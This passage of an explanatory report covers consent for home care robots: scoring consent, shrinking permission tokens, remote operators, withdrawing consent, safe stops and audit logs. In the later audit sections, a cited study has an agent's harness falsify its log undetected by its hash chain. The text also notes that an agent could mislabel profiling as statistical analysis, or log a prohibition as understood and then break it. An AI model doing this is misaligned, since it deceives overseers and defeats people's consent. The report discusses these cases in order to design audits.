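| Ambiguity | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Γ | | | 0.495 | | 0.215 |

The threshold is 0.45, so the bedside robot has to ask before giving the medicine, while a robot may move the pillow without asking.

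### Where the scores fail

The example stops working if the chain is shorter. Haklidir counts three handovers, which must include the patient's own request, because the robots pass the task on only twice. With one handover instead of three, the nurse robot gives the medicine itself, D falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and

Γ = 0.24 + 0.075 + 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.415

Under the score alone, the robot could now proceed, even though "daily care" covers medicine no better when one robot gives it than when three are involved. Γ also stays at or below the threshold for the first 72 minutes after the patient agrees, even with all three handovers, so a team of robots that finished within that time would never have to ask.

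The underlying fault is that Γ measures how ambiguous the person's consent was (A), but not whether they agreed to the action at all. If the woman says plainly that no robot may move her letters, her instruction is unambiguous, so A is close to zero and the score for moving them goes down.

The scope-creep score does depend on what the person permitted, but it averages over all permissions. Suppose the delivery robot ends up with 100 permissions, and the woman granted all of them except one that lets it open her mail. The score is 0.01, which looks like almost perfect compliance. Giving the robot 100 more harmless permissions that she agreed to would halve the score without making her mail any safer. The paper sets no limit for this score and does not include it in Γ.

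Other parts of CoRVE could fix some of these faults. In the medication example, the first layer flags that giving medicine is not an agreed action. Haklidir does not say that this flag alone would stop the robot, and in the example the decision comes from Γ. The middle column below therefore assumes a stricter first layer that blocks anything outside the agreement.

| Fault | Does a strict first layer repair it? | Does the rule for irreversible acts repair it? |
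|---|---|---|
| Medication scores 0.415 after one handover | Yes, because the patient agreed only to daily care | No, because 0.6 is in Tier 2 |
| An action outside the agreement gets a low Γ | Yes | Only if the action is in Tier 3 |
| One dangerous permission among 100 scores 0.01 | Yes, if it checks each permission separately | Only if that permission is for a Tier 3 action |

The rule for irreversible acts also depends on how an engineer labels the action. A robot that puts a tablet in a patient's mouth is both giving medicine (Tier 2) and touching a vulnerable person (Tier 3). The third layer rates only physical actions, so messages get no tier, even though the woman cannot take back what a robot has told the pharmacy.

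The consent tuple's flag for passing on permission is another way to fix this. Unless the patient had explicitly allowed delegation, the nurse robot should not have been able to involve the pharmacy robot. The worked example does not mention the flag.

Haklidir acknowledges that nobody has implemented CoRVE and that its weights and threshold are illustrative values that need calibration for each field. Haklidir suggests starting with structured surveys of regulators, clinicians and operators, then adjusting the values based on how people respond when robots ask again. The second step could go wrong if people get tired of the questions, because a patient who says yes to everything would lead the system to treat those questions as unnecessary. If a robot only inferred the first consent, every later handover rests on what Haklidir calls consent fabrication.

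A designer using Γ should first reject any action that is outside the agreement or whose consent has expired, and use the score only to decide when to ask again about something the person has already permitted. Expiry adds at most 0.2 to the score, so a robot could still move a pillow under expired consent, with a score of 0.34.

### Permissions that can only shrink

Software engineers have a stricter approach, in which nobody can pass on more permission than they hold:

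S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Sₙ

Each robot carries a token, a digitally signed file that shows what the robot may do. A robot that passes on a task issues a new token with the same or fewer permissions, which is called attenuation. If every receiver checks that its token follows this rule, the scope-creep score is always zero.

The usual starting point is OAuth 2.0, the protocol that lets someone allow a calendar service to read their bookings from an airline. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for software agents, notes that OAuth is built for a person who is present to consent and a single handover from one program to one server. Developers who use it unchanged for agents tend to let the agent reuse the person's own token or give it a broad permanent key. Both make it hard to establish later who did what.

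South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose an extension that separates the person from the agent. It works in four steps:

1. The user logs in with an identity provider, which issues a token that identifies the user.
2. The user registers the agent, which gets its own token. This can describe what the agent is able to do and where its limits lie.
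3. The user signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when.
4. The agent presents the tokens to a service, which checks the signatures and limits before it grants access.

The service can then check whether the requester is an AI agent, which user the agent acts for, and whether that user has permitted the request.

For longer chains, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), another proposal for software agents, requires that permissions never grow at a handover and that the receiver validate the whole chain. It also recommends time limits and allows a cap on the number of handovers. However, as of April 2026, no widely deployed token format carried a delegation chain that a receiver could verify cryptographically, according to *AI Identity*.

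For the refill, the woman's token might let the home robot order and collect one prescription from one pharmacy until the end of February. The home robot's token for the delivery robot would let it collect one parcel before five o'clock today. If the home robot added permission to ask what other medicines she takes, the pharmacy would refuse that request, even if the token's other permissions were valid, because the woman's own token does not include that permission.

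Shrinking permissions would not have kept the parcel from her daughter, though. "Collect one parcel" is narrower than "order and collect refills", so the second token passes the test even if it omits the condition about who receives the parcel. The restrictions R have to follow the opposite rule:

R₀ ⊆ R₁ ⊆ R₂ ⊆ … ⊆ Rₙ

Each robot may add restrictions but may not remove any. A token format for home robots should therefore store conditions and exclusions separately from permissions, and the receiver should compare both.

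### What a token proves

A valid chain of tokens proves that certain keys signed certain permissions, that nobody has altered them since, and that no handoff widened them, but not that the right person consented. In this household, the daughter holds the account, so her token would pass every check at the pharmacy even though the medicines are her mother's. South and colleagues' design identifies the user and the agent but has no separate entry for the person the task affects. A designer could add the number of the mother's consent record, which the receiver would look up before acting.

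*OpenID Connect for Agents* requires the delegator, the party passing on the task, to authorize each handover. The delegator is a person at the first handover, but usually a machine from the second onwards. The requirement therefore gives the person no say in later handovers unless their own consent record names the robots that may receive the task.

It also matters which device receives the request. *AI Identity* describes CIBA, a protocol that lets a request start on one device and the person approve it on another. The home robot could ask about a refill, and the woman could answer on a tablet by her bed. If the manufacturer sent requests to the account holder's phone by default, the daughter, who holds the account, would answer for her.

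Tokens do not remove ambiguity either. If the first token permits "everything needed to keep the kitchen tidy", throwing out old food may be a valid subset of that permission. South and colleagues argue that instructions in ordinary language are too imprecise to enforce alone. They recommend having a language model translate the instructions into structured permissions that the user reviews. They would base those permissions mainly on resources, such as folders and databases, because software can list resources more easily than tasks. This works less well in a home. A folder can be made read-only, but a robot with access to the bathroom can clean the bath, read the labels in the cabinet or walk in on someone.

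Most physical objects also can't check the token and refuse a request, as a pharmacy's server can. A kitchen drawer opens for any robot that pulls the handle. The receiving robot therefore has to check the chain at its own enforcement point and refuse tasks that arrive without a valid one. If another company makes the delivery robot, the woman depends on that company to have built this check.

Two robots with the same permission may not be equally suited to using it. South and colleagues give the example of a text-only medical agent that logs in with a physician's full access. It cannot process a specialist's video assessment, so it bases its diagnosis on the written notes, and the physician overlooks the small warning that it did not use all the information. Similarly, the home robot could pass a task to a delivery robot without a microphone. That robot might have valid permission to hand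 the woman a parcel, but it wouldn't hear her say "leave it outside". Its identity token should list such limits so that the home robot can choose a different helper.

Sending the full consent record with every task would give later robots the missing context, but it would also reveal to the delivery company when the woman takes her tablets and where she sits. South and colleagues discuss verifiable credentials, a format that lets the holder disclose only the claims a receiver needs. The delivery robot needs the instruction "hand to the resident only" but not the reason for it. If its instructions don't cover a situation, such as nobody answering the door, it should check with the home robot instead of deciding for itself.

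### Handing the controls to a person

A remote operator who takes over a home robot also receives a delegated task. According to 1X's *NEO*, the product page for the company's humanoid, owners can pilot the robot themselves from anywhere with a phone and a virtual reality headset, in addition to the scheduled sessions with a 1X employee. The daughter could therefore become a remote operator too, and approval rules written for company employees might not apply to her.

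The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, admitted that people would at first do most of the robot's work remotely. OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* noted in August that 1X had not specified which functions would work without human help at launch. The company's launch announcement, *1X NEO Home Robot Order Today* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), lists opening the door to guests among the things NEO would do from the first day. A guest may not know that a remote operator can see them through the robot's cameras.

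Reports agree on what the company promises about owner approval and no-go zones, but they differ on blurring. The Robot Report mentions blurred faces, while The Jerusalem Post mentions blurred figures. If only faces are blurred, the operator could still see the body of someone getting dressed. Blurring also doesn't limit what the operator hears.

The contract documents give a buyer little to rely on. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) state that product information on the site is a general illustration, not a warranty. The terms of sale may contain firmer commitments, but customers see them only when they buy. Anyone who places a pre-order also declares consent to 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025). The version of October 27, 2025 covers contact details, payments and website activity, but does not mention the robot's cameras, microphones or remote operators. A buyer would need to check the terms of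 sale for all three before paying the balance.

### What an owner can verify

| Promise | What the owner can check | What the owner has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| No operator without approval | Whether the robot's light rings signal an operator outside approved sessions | That nobody is watching when the rings look normal |
| No-go zones | Whether the robot stops at the door, also when an operator steers it | That the operator cannot look in through an open door |
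| Blurring | Nothing, unless 1X shows the operator's picture | How much the blur hides and how often it fails |
| Opting out of data use | Whether the setting is on | That no recordings from the home go into training |

An owner could not reliably detect hidden sessions by monitoring the home network. SMARTmania reports that NEO sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers while it works by itself, reportedly without the servers storing it, so an upload does not prove that someone is watching. The robot also has its own 5G connection, according to 1X, and traffic sent over it would not pass through the owner's router.

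The light rings are useful only to people who can see them and know what the colors mean. According to the product page, they show the robot's state, such as battery and attention, so a visitor could easily mistake an operator's color for a low-battery signal. A spoken announcement at the start and end of each session would be better for the woman, with a reminder if somebody new enters the room.

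The opt-out matters most before the first session. TechRadar quotes privacy lawyer Kathleen McGee, who warns that once a company has trained a model on sensitive data, completely undoing that use is virtually impossible. She adds that recordings an owner considers private may be obtained through a subpoena or search warrant, or by a hacker. Børnich also acknowledges that security breaches are still possible.

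An outside inspector could test much more than an owner can. The inspector could sit at an operator's desk while a colleague in a test home walks past the camera, leaves a bank statement on the table and opens the door of a forbidden bedroom. The inspector could also test the promise about approval by trying to connect without it, or after a session has ended. 1X could publish the results without revealing anything about real customers.

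### Limiting a session

Haklidir's severity score would be a poor guide to when an operator needs fresh consent. Suppose the woman asks the robot to fold her laundry and it immediately passes the job to an operator. Folding is easy to undo, her instruction is clear, and no time has passed. With an irreversibility of 0.1, two handovers and an ambiguity of 0.1,

Γ = 0.4(0.1) + 0.2(0) + 0.2(0.4) + 0.2(0.1) = 0.14

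This score is lower than the one for the pillow, even though a stranger is now looking at her underwear. Γ has no term for who receives a task or what they learn from it.

Each session should instead have its own consent record. The record should limit the session to one task, certain rooms and a fixed time, and state whether the operator may listen. The robot can enforce most of this if the operator's commands pass through the same enforcement point as the planner's. The operator could then fold the laundry but not open the desk drawer, even to help. The woman has to give this consent herself. Her daughter may book the appointment, but the robot should ask the mother again when the operator is about to connect, since the mother may have a visitor or feel unwell.

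A human operator can talk to the woman, which is an advantage over another robot. If the operator finds a letter among the towels, they can ask her where she wants it. But after their permission expires, a person still remembers what they saw. A warning ten minutes before each session would give her time to put away her letters and tablets, and to tell the carer that somebody else will be watching.

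## Stopping when consent is withdrawn

A person can change her mind while the robot is holding her. Suppose it is washing the woman's left arm when she says, "That's enough, stop." The programmer needs to handle this differently from expired consent or an emergency.

The woman's consent expires at a known time, so the robot can avoid starting a ten-minute wash five minutes before then. But she can also withdraw it without notice or a reason. An emergency stop is poorly suited to this because it is meant for danger. It halts the whole machine, and after someone resets it, nothing prevents the robot from reaching for her arm again. Universal Robots, a maker of industrial arms, reserves its red button for emergencies and advises against making it part of a daily routine, whereas cutting a wash short is a routine decision.

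In *ARC-2*, an untested proposal for supervising robots after deployment, Eide and Holt (2026) argue that withdrawing a robot's authority and stopping its movement are separate decisions. In their example, a robot loses its authorization halfway through moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair, and freezing there could injure the patient. The woman's "stop" should therefore immediately end the robot's permission to wash her, even if the arm needs a few seconds to let go safely.

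### Permission that can end during an action

The theory behind this is usage control. Conventional access control checks a request once, and the access then continues without further checks. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, added checks during use, with digital files such as e-books and music in mind. In simplified form, use may continue at time t only if

A(t) and B(t) and C(t)

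are all true. A stands for authorizations, which depend on attributes of the user and of the thing used. B stands for obligations, things the user must keep doing, and C for conditions in the surroundings. During the wash, A could be that the woman's consent for her left arm still stands, B that the robot announces each part of the body before touching it, and C that the bathroom door is closed. If the carer opens the door, the permission lapses even though the robot was right to start.

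The system can check continuously or at intervals. If the checks are two seconds apart, the robot could keep acting for almost two seconds after consent is withdrawn. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) describes a later version of the model, UCON+, in which a changed attribute triggers a new check. In the architecture from *Integrating Usage Control into Distributed Ledger Technology for Internet of Things Privacy* (2023), software that finds a violation during use sends the enforcement point a message revoking access.

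Ending access to a song harms nobody, but stopping a robot abruptly could, because its arm has momentum and may be supporting someone. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) extends usage control in a way that suits robots better. The system determines how much freedom to act is still justified, instead of only whether the current use may continue. After being told to stop, the robot would lose permission to wash the woman but keep permission to release her arm.

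### Recognizing a withdrawal

*VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) tested a spoken stop command on a low-cost physical robot arm mounted beside a wheelchair tray. A detector on the device listens continuously for "stop" and sends the command to the arm's controller, bypassing the language model that interprets ordinary requests. The arm stopped moving in all 20 trials, a median of 210 milliseconds after the end of the word. Lab members ran these tests on a fixed setup, and a study with wheelchair users was still awaiting ethics approval.

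The robot should accept several signals because each can fail.

| Signal | How the robot can detect it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed word | A detector on the robot | Noise drowns it out, or the television triggers it |
| A raised palm | Camera | The robot's own arm blocks the view |
| Pulling away | Force or joint sensors | A small shift in the chair looks similar |
| A button or switch | A direct connection to the controller | It is out of reach |

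Ordinary collision protection does not replace these signals because, as Xiao and Cossovich point out, it responds to contact or excessive force, not to what the user wants.

People also refuse in words that no detector lists, such as "I'm cold" or "leave it". *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots* (2025) describes a talking robot that yields immediately when it hears "stop" or its own name, and classifies other interruptions before responding. A robot that touches people could slow down while it classifies what they said.

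### How far the arm travels

If 0.8 seconds pass between the woman's word and the command to brake, and the hand moves at 0.25 meters per second, it travels

0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 m

before it even begins to slow down. Braking adds v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. At 0.5 meters per second squared, that is another 6 centimeters, or 26 in total. At 0.1 meters per second, the total would be 9 centimeters. These are illustrative values, but they show why the robot should move slowly near a face.

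A hand moving at 0.25 meters per second would travel at most about 5 centimeters during VoiceGuard's median delay, which includes braking. Delays are longer when the robot has to interpret a sentence. *Marvin* (2021), a paper on an older home robot, reports a delay of less than half a second for a trigger word but 1.45 seconds for a command, during which the same hand would travel 36 centimeters. The robot understood 100% of commands in a quiet room but 84% with people talking nearby. *End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act* (2025) presents a model that listens while it acts and cancels an action when someone interrupts, but it works in one-second blocks, which could delay the stop by up to a second.

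A keyword detector that responds faster usually makes more mistakes. *Latency Control for Keyword Spotting* (Jose, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a single setting that trades delay against accuracy. Designers should favor speed for a stop word, because a robot that stops by mistake usually just loses time, while a voice assistant that wakes up by mistake may record a private conversation.

People also take time to notice a mistake and respond. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 participants watched a robot and said "stop" when it made a mistake. For errors in the first step of the task, they took 5.1 seconds on average from the start of the robot's function. This includes the time before the mistake became visible, so their reaction time was shorter. When the robot's eyes gave extra information about what it was doing, the average over all errors fell from 10.3 to 9.5 seconds. That 0.8-second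 saving is as long as the whole delay in the example above, so showing people what the robot is about to do can save as much time as better electronics.

### Deciding what the withdrawal covers

"Stop" could apply to this movement, the whole wash, all future washes, or everything the robot is doing. The robot should first stop touching the woman and then ask what she meant, because treating "stop" in its broadest sense for a minute does little harm. It could say, "Shall I leave the washing for today, or not do it again?" It should not resume until she answers. Some industrial stops end automatically when the obstacle moves away, but a robot must not start washing again just because the woman has lowered her hand.

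Withdrawing consent can also remove the basis for other tasks. *NAQD Env* (2026), a benchmark for language agents, tests whether an agent withdraws only the actions that depend on something that has become invalid. Suppose the woman no longer wants a remote operator to see her home. The operator must stop folding the laundry. The robot can still bring her tablets, because it does that without the operator, and it can continue mopping if it has another way to get help. In the benchmark, an action may resume only after every reason for stopping it has gone, and withdrawing an action never undoes effects that have already occurred.

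### Reaching every robot and operator

Haklidir acknowledges that CoRVE, the proposed framework for tracking consent between robots, does not yet model active withdrawal. Sending a halt signal along a chain of robots within a guaranteed time remains an open engineering problem. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the same concern from a workshop of 30 experts, that an agent further down the chain may keep working because it assumes the consent still holds.

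Tests on software agents suggest that this worry is justified. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, examined six widely used frameworks for building agents. Five could pause for a human's approval before an action, but in all five the pause stopped only one branch of the work, and an action in a parallel branch went ahead while the human was still deciding. Some cancelled tasks also took effect after the framework had reported them as cancelled. When live models ran on unmodified frameworks, 215 of 1,200 runs let an action through in this way. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models usually made changes one at a time, so the fault stayed hidden.

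Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through. After a cancellation, the gate refuses any further action from that task, even if the program is still running. It blocked every violation measured in the six frameworks. Each robot in a home could do the same at its own enforcement point by refusing any command that relies on a withdrawn consent record. If a robot has a remote operator, it should cut off their video and controls itself, because the operator may not immediately read a message asking them to stop. The robot must then be able to finish safely without the operator.

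### Bringing the action to a safe end

Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains the three stop categories used in machinery standards. The last column applies them to a robot lifting the woman.

| Category | What happens | Risk during a lift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately, and each joint brakes as fast as it can | The arms may leave their path and jolt or drop her |
| 1 | The robot brakes along its planned path, then power goes off | She hangs in the air until someone restores power or frees her |
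| 2 | The robot brakes under control and keeps its power | She still hangs in the air, but the robot can lower her |

Schneider Electric notes in its summary of the emergency-stop standard that the choice of stop category depends on a risk assessment. Category 2 is the most useful for withdrawal because the robot can still move afterwards, but it isn't enough by itself. A robot hand that stops abruptly while holding a mug of tea may spill it on her, and one that loses power may drop the mug.

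The EU's Machinery Regulation addresses part of this problem. It requires lifting machinery to keep loads from falling unexpectedly when power fails or the operator stops working. Machines that lift people must not endanger them by speeding up or slowing down. These rules are worded for hoists and lifts, so it is not obvious how all of them apply to a robot's arms.

A humanoid that suddenly locks its joints may topple over, according to RPTU's *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a university project page. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) proposes estimating whether the robot can stop safely from its current position, and damping its joints if it can't. As of August 2026, no published machine-specific standard covered self-balancing industrial robots, according to *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026).

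Eide and Holt propose a gradual sequence. The robot switches to a restricted mode, slows down, reaches a safe intermediate position and asks a qualified person to take over. If nobody does in time, it makes a category 1 or 2 stop. A collision or excessive force may still require a category 0 stop. Eide and Holt designed this sequence for a supervisor who revokes the robot's authorization, so it does not settle whether the robot may keep touching a patient who has said no.

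Before the first lift, the robot could say to the patient, "If you tell me to stop while I'm holding you, I'll lower you onto the nearest seat or bed. Is that all right?" Her answer becomes part of the consent record.

| Action | Danger of an immediate halt | Pre-agreed ending |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting her | She hangs in the air or falls | Lower her to the nearest safe support |
| Handing her tea | The tea spills, or the mug falls | Keep hold of the mug and move it away to a table |
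| Steadying her elbow | She loses her support | Hold still until she has her balance, then let go |
| Washing her arm | Usually small | Lift the sponge away and offer a towel |

A manufacturer could abuse this by defining the safe ending as finishing the job. The ending should therefore be the quickest safe way to let go, whatever the original task was, and it should have a time limit. If the bed is closer than the wheelchair, the robot should take her back to bed. If both are equally close, it should ask her.

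### When the connection fails

The woman's own "stop" should never depend on a network, and in VoiceGuard it doesn't. A connection matters when she withdraws consent from another room or when a second robot is out on an errand. If that second robot loses contact, it cannot detect whether she has withdrawn consent.

| Choice | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop immediately | No action continues on consent that the robot cannot check | A weak signal interrupts harmless work and could strand someone during a lift |
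| Finish the current step | The person and the objects end up somewhere safe | A withdrawal has no effect until the step ends |
| Continue on a short-lived local permission | Brief outages cause no interruption | The robot may act on withdrawn consent until the permission expires |

*Athena* (2026) describes a rescue robot designed to stop immediately. Its remote emergency stop cuts the power if no message arrives for 300 milliseconds. The paper reports that the stop was reliable when switched 1,000 times in each of five settings, including through a building wall. The tests timed how quickly the power came back, but not how quickly it went off. Cutting the power suits a tracked vehicle but not a robot holding a person.

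A robot moving at 0.25 meters per second with a local permission that lasts 30 seconds could travel 7.5 meters after the woman has said no. That is tolerable for a delivery robot in a corridor. If the robot is touching someone, it is better to make only the movements needed to end contact safely, and if it is using a camera, to stop sending pictures immediately.

### False alarms

The robot may hear "stop" from a television as clearly as from the woman. *Noise-Agnostic Multitask Whisper Training for Reducing False Alarm Errors in Call-for-Help Detection* (2025) reports that false alarms rose substantially when its detector was used in real surroundings. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, had four language models controlling a simulated home robot judge whether calls were genuine. Instructions that made the models ignore more false calls also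 made them respond less to real hazards.

A robot is safer if any voice can stop it and restarting it is harder. In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025), a robot arm stays halted after someone says "STOP" until the user says "OKAY". In tests with three speakers, the detector recognized both words in every trial. But people often say "okay" in other contexts, such as on the phone, so before restarting, a home robot should ask a specific question and wait for an answer from the person it will touch.

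A household that gets tired of frequent false stops may switch the detector off, so the robot should log each false stop and let the woman choose another word.

### People who cannot speak or move easily

Someone who needs a robotic arm often can't push it away. A hold-to-run control, which lets the machine move only while someone keeps pressing it, may work better for them. The Machinery Regulation generally requires these controls for powered lifting machinery. A robot could use a switch pressed by the hand, head or foot, so that the person withdraws consent by letting go. Letting go should trigger the safe ending, since a sudden freeze could leave the person suspended in the air.

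Holding a switch is tiring, and a muscle spasm could keep it pressed. The robot could instead work in short steps and wait for a signal before each one, but this makes a wash slower. A carer should test any method with the person in the position they will be in during the task, because someone who can reach a button while sitting up may not be able to when lying on their side. If the only signal the person can give is not working, the robot should not start.

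### Disputes between household members

Suppose the woman says "stop" during a wash and her daughter says, "Keep going, she's nearly done." The robot should stop, because it is touching the mother. The Machinery Regulation takes a similar approach to machines that lift people. As a general rule, the people being lifted must be able to control the upward and downward movement, and their controls override all others except the emergency stop.

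If the daughter says "stop" and the mother wants to continue, the robot should pause, because the daughter may have noticed a danger. But the pause must not change the mother's consent record. Otherwise, the daughter could end her mother's washes for good by objecting to each one. If there is no danger, the mother can tell the robot to continue.

Withdrawn consent is harder to handle in shared rooms. If the morning carer objects to the camera while the woman wants the robot to mop, the robot can wait until the carer has left or use sensors that don't record her. Jenkins and colleagues conclude that agents acting for several people need ways to negotiate group consent, but they don't propose any.

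### Data already collected

When a person withdraws consent under the GDPR, the organization must stop any use of their data that relied on that consent, but the withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful. The person can have the data erased unless the organization has another legal ground for keeping it.

Finding all the data is difficult. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of an agent that shares a user's address with a restaurant and then fails to get a table, but the restaurant still has the address. They also note that an agent's memory can mix stored experiences with information it needs for its work, which makes deletion hard. If the robot has learned from photos that the woman keeps her tablets behind the tea, deleting the photos leaves that knowledge in its map of the kitchen.

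Park and Sandhu treat records created during use, such as a log of the songs someone has played, as objects that also need protection. For the wash, these would include force readings and notes about which parts of her body were sore. The robot should therefore keep a list of everything it made from her data and everyone who received a copy, and ask each recipient to delete their copy.

The robot should then tell her the result, for example, "I have deleted the pictures here. The manufacturer has not confirmed yet, and the pharmacy is keeping your order." It should also keep a short record of the withdrawal.

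## Auditing and testing a consent system

Suppose one of the woman's hospital letters has disappeared and she suspects the robot. An auditor who wasn't there has only the log as evidence, so it must record enough detail to establish whether the robot threw the letter away and, if so, whether the fault lay in the consent record, a rule, the camera software or the arm.

| Log entry | In this case | What the auditor can check |
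|---|---|---|
| Consent record and its version | R-0431, in force since December 3 | Whether she had agreed to anything like this |
| Rule and its version | "Recycle leaflets", version 6 | Whether the rule matches the record |
| Facts the software believed, with source, time and certainty | "Leaflet", from the camera at 14:03, 97% | Whether the robot mistook the letter for something else |
| Decision | Allow | Whether the policy engine applied the rule correctly |
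| Action performed | Gripper opened above the recycling box at 14:04 | Whether the robot did what the engine had allowed |

With the first three entries, the auditor can rerun an engine like Cedar. A different decision would mean that someone had changed the log or the engine had malfunctioned. If the decision is the same, as with the glossy hospital letter in an earlier section, the label "leaflet" is the most likely error. The auditor needs a picture of the item to check it. Storing a picture of every sheet of paper in the house would be intrusive, but the robot could keep one of each item it discards in its own memory for a week or two.

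The entry for the action should come from the arm's sensors, because a command shows only the intended movement. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for a robot's equivalent of a flight recorder, with separate fields for each motor's commanded and actual positions. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot.

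The draft would need additions to cover consent. The field for a decision and its reason is optional, and there is no field for a consent record, although a manufacturer could put the record's number in one of the free fields. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites its oldest entries, so the entry about the letter might be gone before anyone notices that the letter is missing. Each entry has a checksum that detects accidental damage, but anyone who edits an entry can calculate a new checksum.

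European law will require some logs, but not for the woman's benefit. The Machinery Regulation, available on EUR-Lex, requires a log of interventions and safety-software versions to be kept for five years after each upload. For machines that learn, manufacturers must also keep data on safety-related decisions for one year. Both logs serve only to show an authority that the machine conforms to the rules, and a decision to recycle a letter is probably not safety-related. The AI Act's logging rule, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, also covers events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, but EUROGIP reports that the Act's technical duties no longer apply directly to machinery.

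### Why an unaltered log can still be false

Engineers often protect a log with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the links after it. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a chain that also uses a secret key. The chain detected all 500 alterations, including edits, deletions and swapped entries.

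A hash chain protects only what the software wrote down. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a similar design for software agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. In *Hearsay* (2026), Dai, Yang and colleagues made the program that runs a coding agent falsify its own log in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the language model in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The program's hash chain passed verification in all 28. A separate ledger, which recorded the traffic with the model and the processes on the computer, exposed every falsehood.

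Careful reading could not adequately replace the ledger for detecting altered logs. When the researchers made one change to each of 115 logs, a majority of three human readers noticed only 37% of the changes and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered logs.

A robot's motor controller could keep the second account, since it can record when and where the gripper opened without relying on the planner. For errands, *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving a request sign a receipt for it. The pharmacy could sign one for a refill, but a letter put in the recycling box would have no receipt because no service receives it.

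The woman's spoken answers are harder to confirm. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguishes an approval that an independent server recorded, with the exact recipient and attachment, from a click that the agent's own interface logged. If the robot's speech software logged a "yes", the auditor has only the robot's record of what she said. A short audio clip would be better evidence, if she agrees to be recorded.

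Zhao also explains how to turn a manufacturer's promise into a claim an auditor can check. The claim must name the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, "The robot always asks before it throws things away" could become "every item that this robot discarded in December was on a list that the resident had approved the same day". One clear exception contradicts the claim. To find the claim supported, the auditor needs evidence that the records include every discarded item. If a record is missing, the auditor should give the verdict "undecidable" and say which record would have settled the question.

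These logs can reveal as much about the woman as her consent records do, and she may ask for their deletion. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a software-agent log that erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their fingerprints, so the chain can still be verified. The log still shows that each decision was made and what its outcome was, and this information can also be private.

### Anumati's records of acceptance and adherence

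*Anumati*, the protocol for software agents mentioned in the first section, is one of the few designs that link consent to a log of individual actions. Its author had earlier built a system that recorded which version of a company's terms each user accepted. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. The system could prove that people had accepted the terms, but not that they had understood or followed them.

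The protocol therefore uses three kinds of record:

1. The policy document contains a service's terms as separate clauses, with a version number and a fingerprint of the whole text. A clause that changes its meaning gets a new identifier.
2. The consent record contains the calling agent's response to every clause, including whether it understood the clause and whether it disputes it. The record includes the policy's fingerprint and a link to the agent's previous consent record.
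3. The adherence event is an entry that the agent makes before each action. It names the clause that applies, the decision (permit, deny or escalate) and the reason in ordinary language, and links to the consent record and the previous event.

The consent record is proof of acceptance, and the paper calls the trail of adherence events proof of adherence. Digital signatures are optional, and the audit report from the paper's demonstration has an empty signature field. If both parties agreed to rewrite the history, signatures would not reveal it, so the protocol also lets them store fingerprints in an outside ledger.

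The author wrote a formal model of the protocol and used software to explore every state the model could reach with up to three policy versions, two versions of the agent's capabilities and four adherence events for each period of consent. Nine properties held. Seven are safety properties, for example, that no agent uses a skill without a consent record and that a disputed clause never leads to a permit. The other two require that a change in the policy or the agent eventually leads to a new consent record. The check does not prove that the properties hold for longer histories, or that the program people install matches the model.

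The protocol adds little computing time. On a laptop, checking one consent record for a ten-clause policy took a median of 20 microseconds, and checking a trail of 1,000 adherence events took 265 microseconds. These figures exclude network delays, and the software did not yet check signatures. A call to an agent elsewhere on the internet typically takes 20 to 100 milliseconds, so network delays would add far more time than these checks.

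### What an adherence event proves

The paper claims that adherence records prove compliance as well as agreement. This claim is too strong, because the agent reports on itself. The paper acknowledges that a malicious agent could record that it understood a prohibition and then break it, but argues that the false entry would at least make bad faith easier to show. The entry helps only if somebody has other evidence of what the agent did.

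In the demonstration, a marketing agent requests two analyses of customer data. The protocol blocks the one labeled "behavioural profiling" and permits the one labeled "statistical analysis". The marketing agent supplies these labels itself, so it could presumably have gained permission for the profiling by labeling it "statistical analysis". In the protocol's stricter mode, the service makes the decision, but it would still need accurate information about the purpose.

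A written reason may also differ from the real cause of a decision, and the protocol's validators can't detect this because they check only the structure and links of the records. An auditor can test a reason by changing the fact it depends on. If the planner writes that it stayed out of the bedroom because the woman was dressing, the auditor can repeat the request while she is at lunch. If the robot still stays out, the stated reason was at best incomplete. In a conventional policy engine, the matching rule is the cause of the decision, so the log should store that rule and include the planner's explanation only as a comment.

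The biggest obstacle to using Anumati in a home is still that the party giving consent is a program, and "understood" means only that the program has processed a clause. The human appears only as the principal for whom the agent acts. The protocol could record what a delivery company's robot agreed to do with the woman's address, but not whether she agreed to let the robot take her arm.

### Asking again after a software update

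Anumati's approach to software changes is more useful for robots. Each consent record includes a fingerprint of the agent's language model, tools and settings. If the fingerprint changes, the agent may not use any skill until it has evaluated the policy again, because the software that accepted the terms has changed. A new policy or a different human principal also requires new consent.
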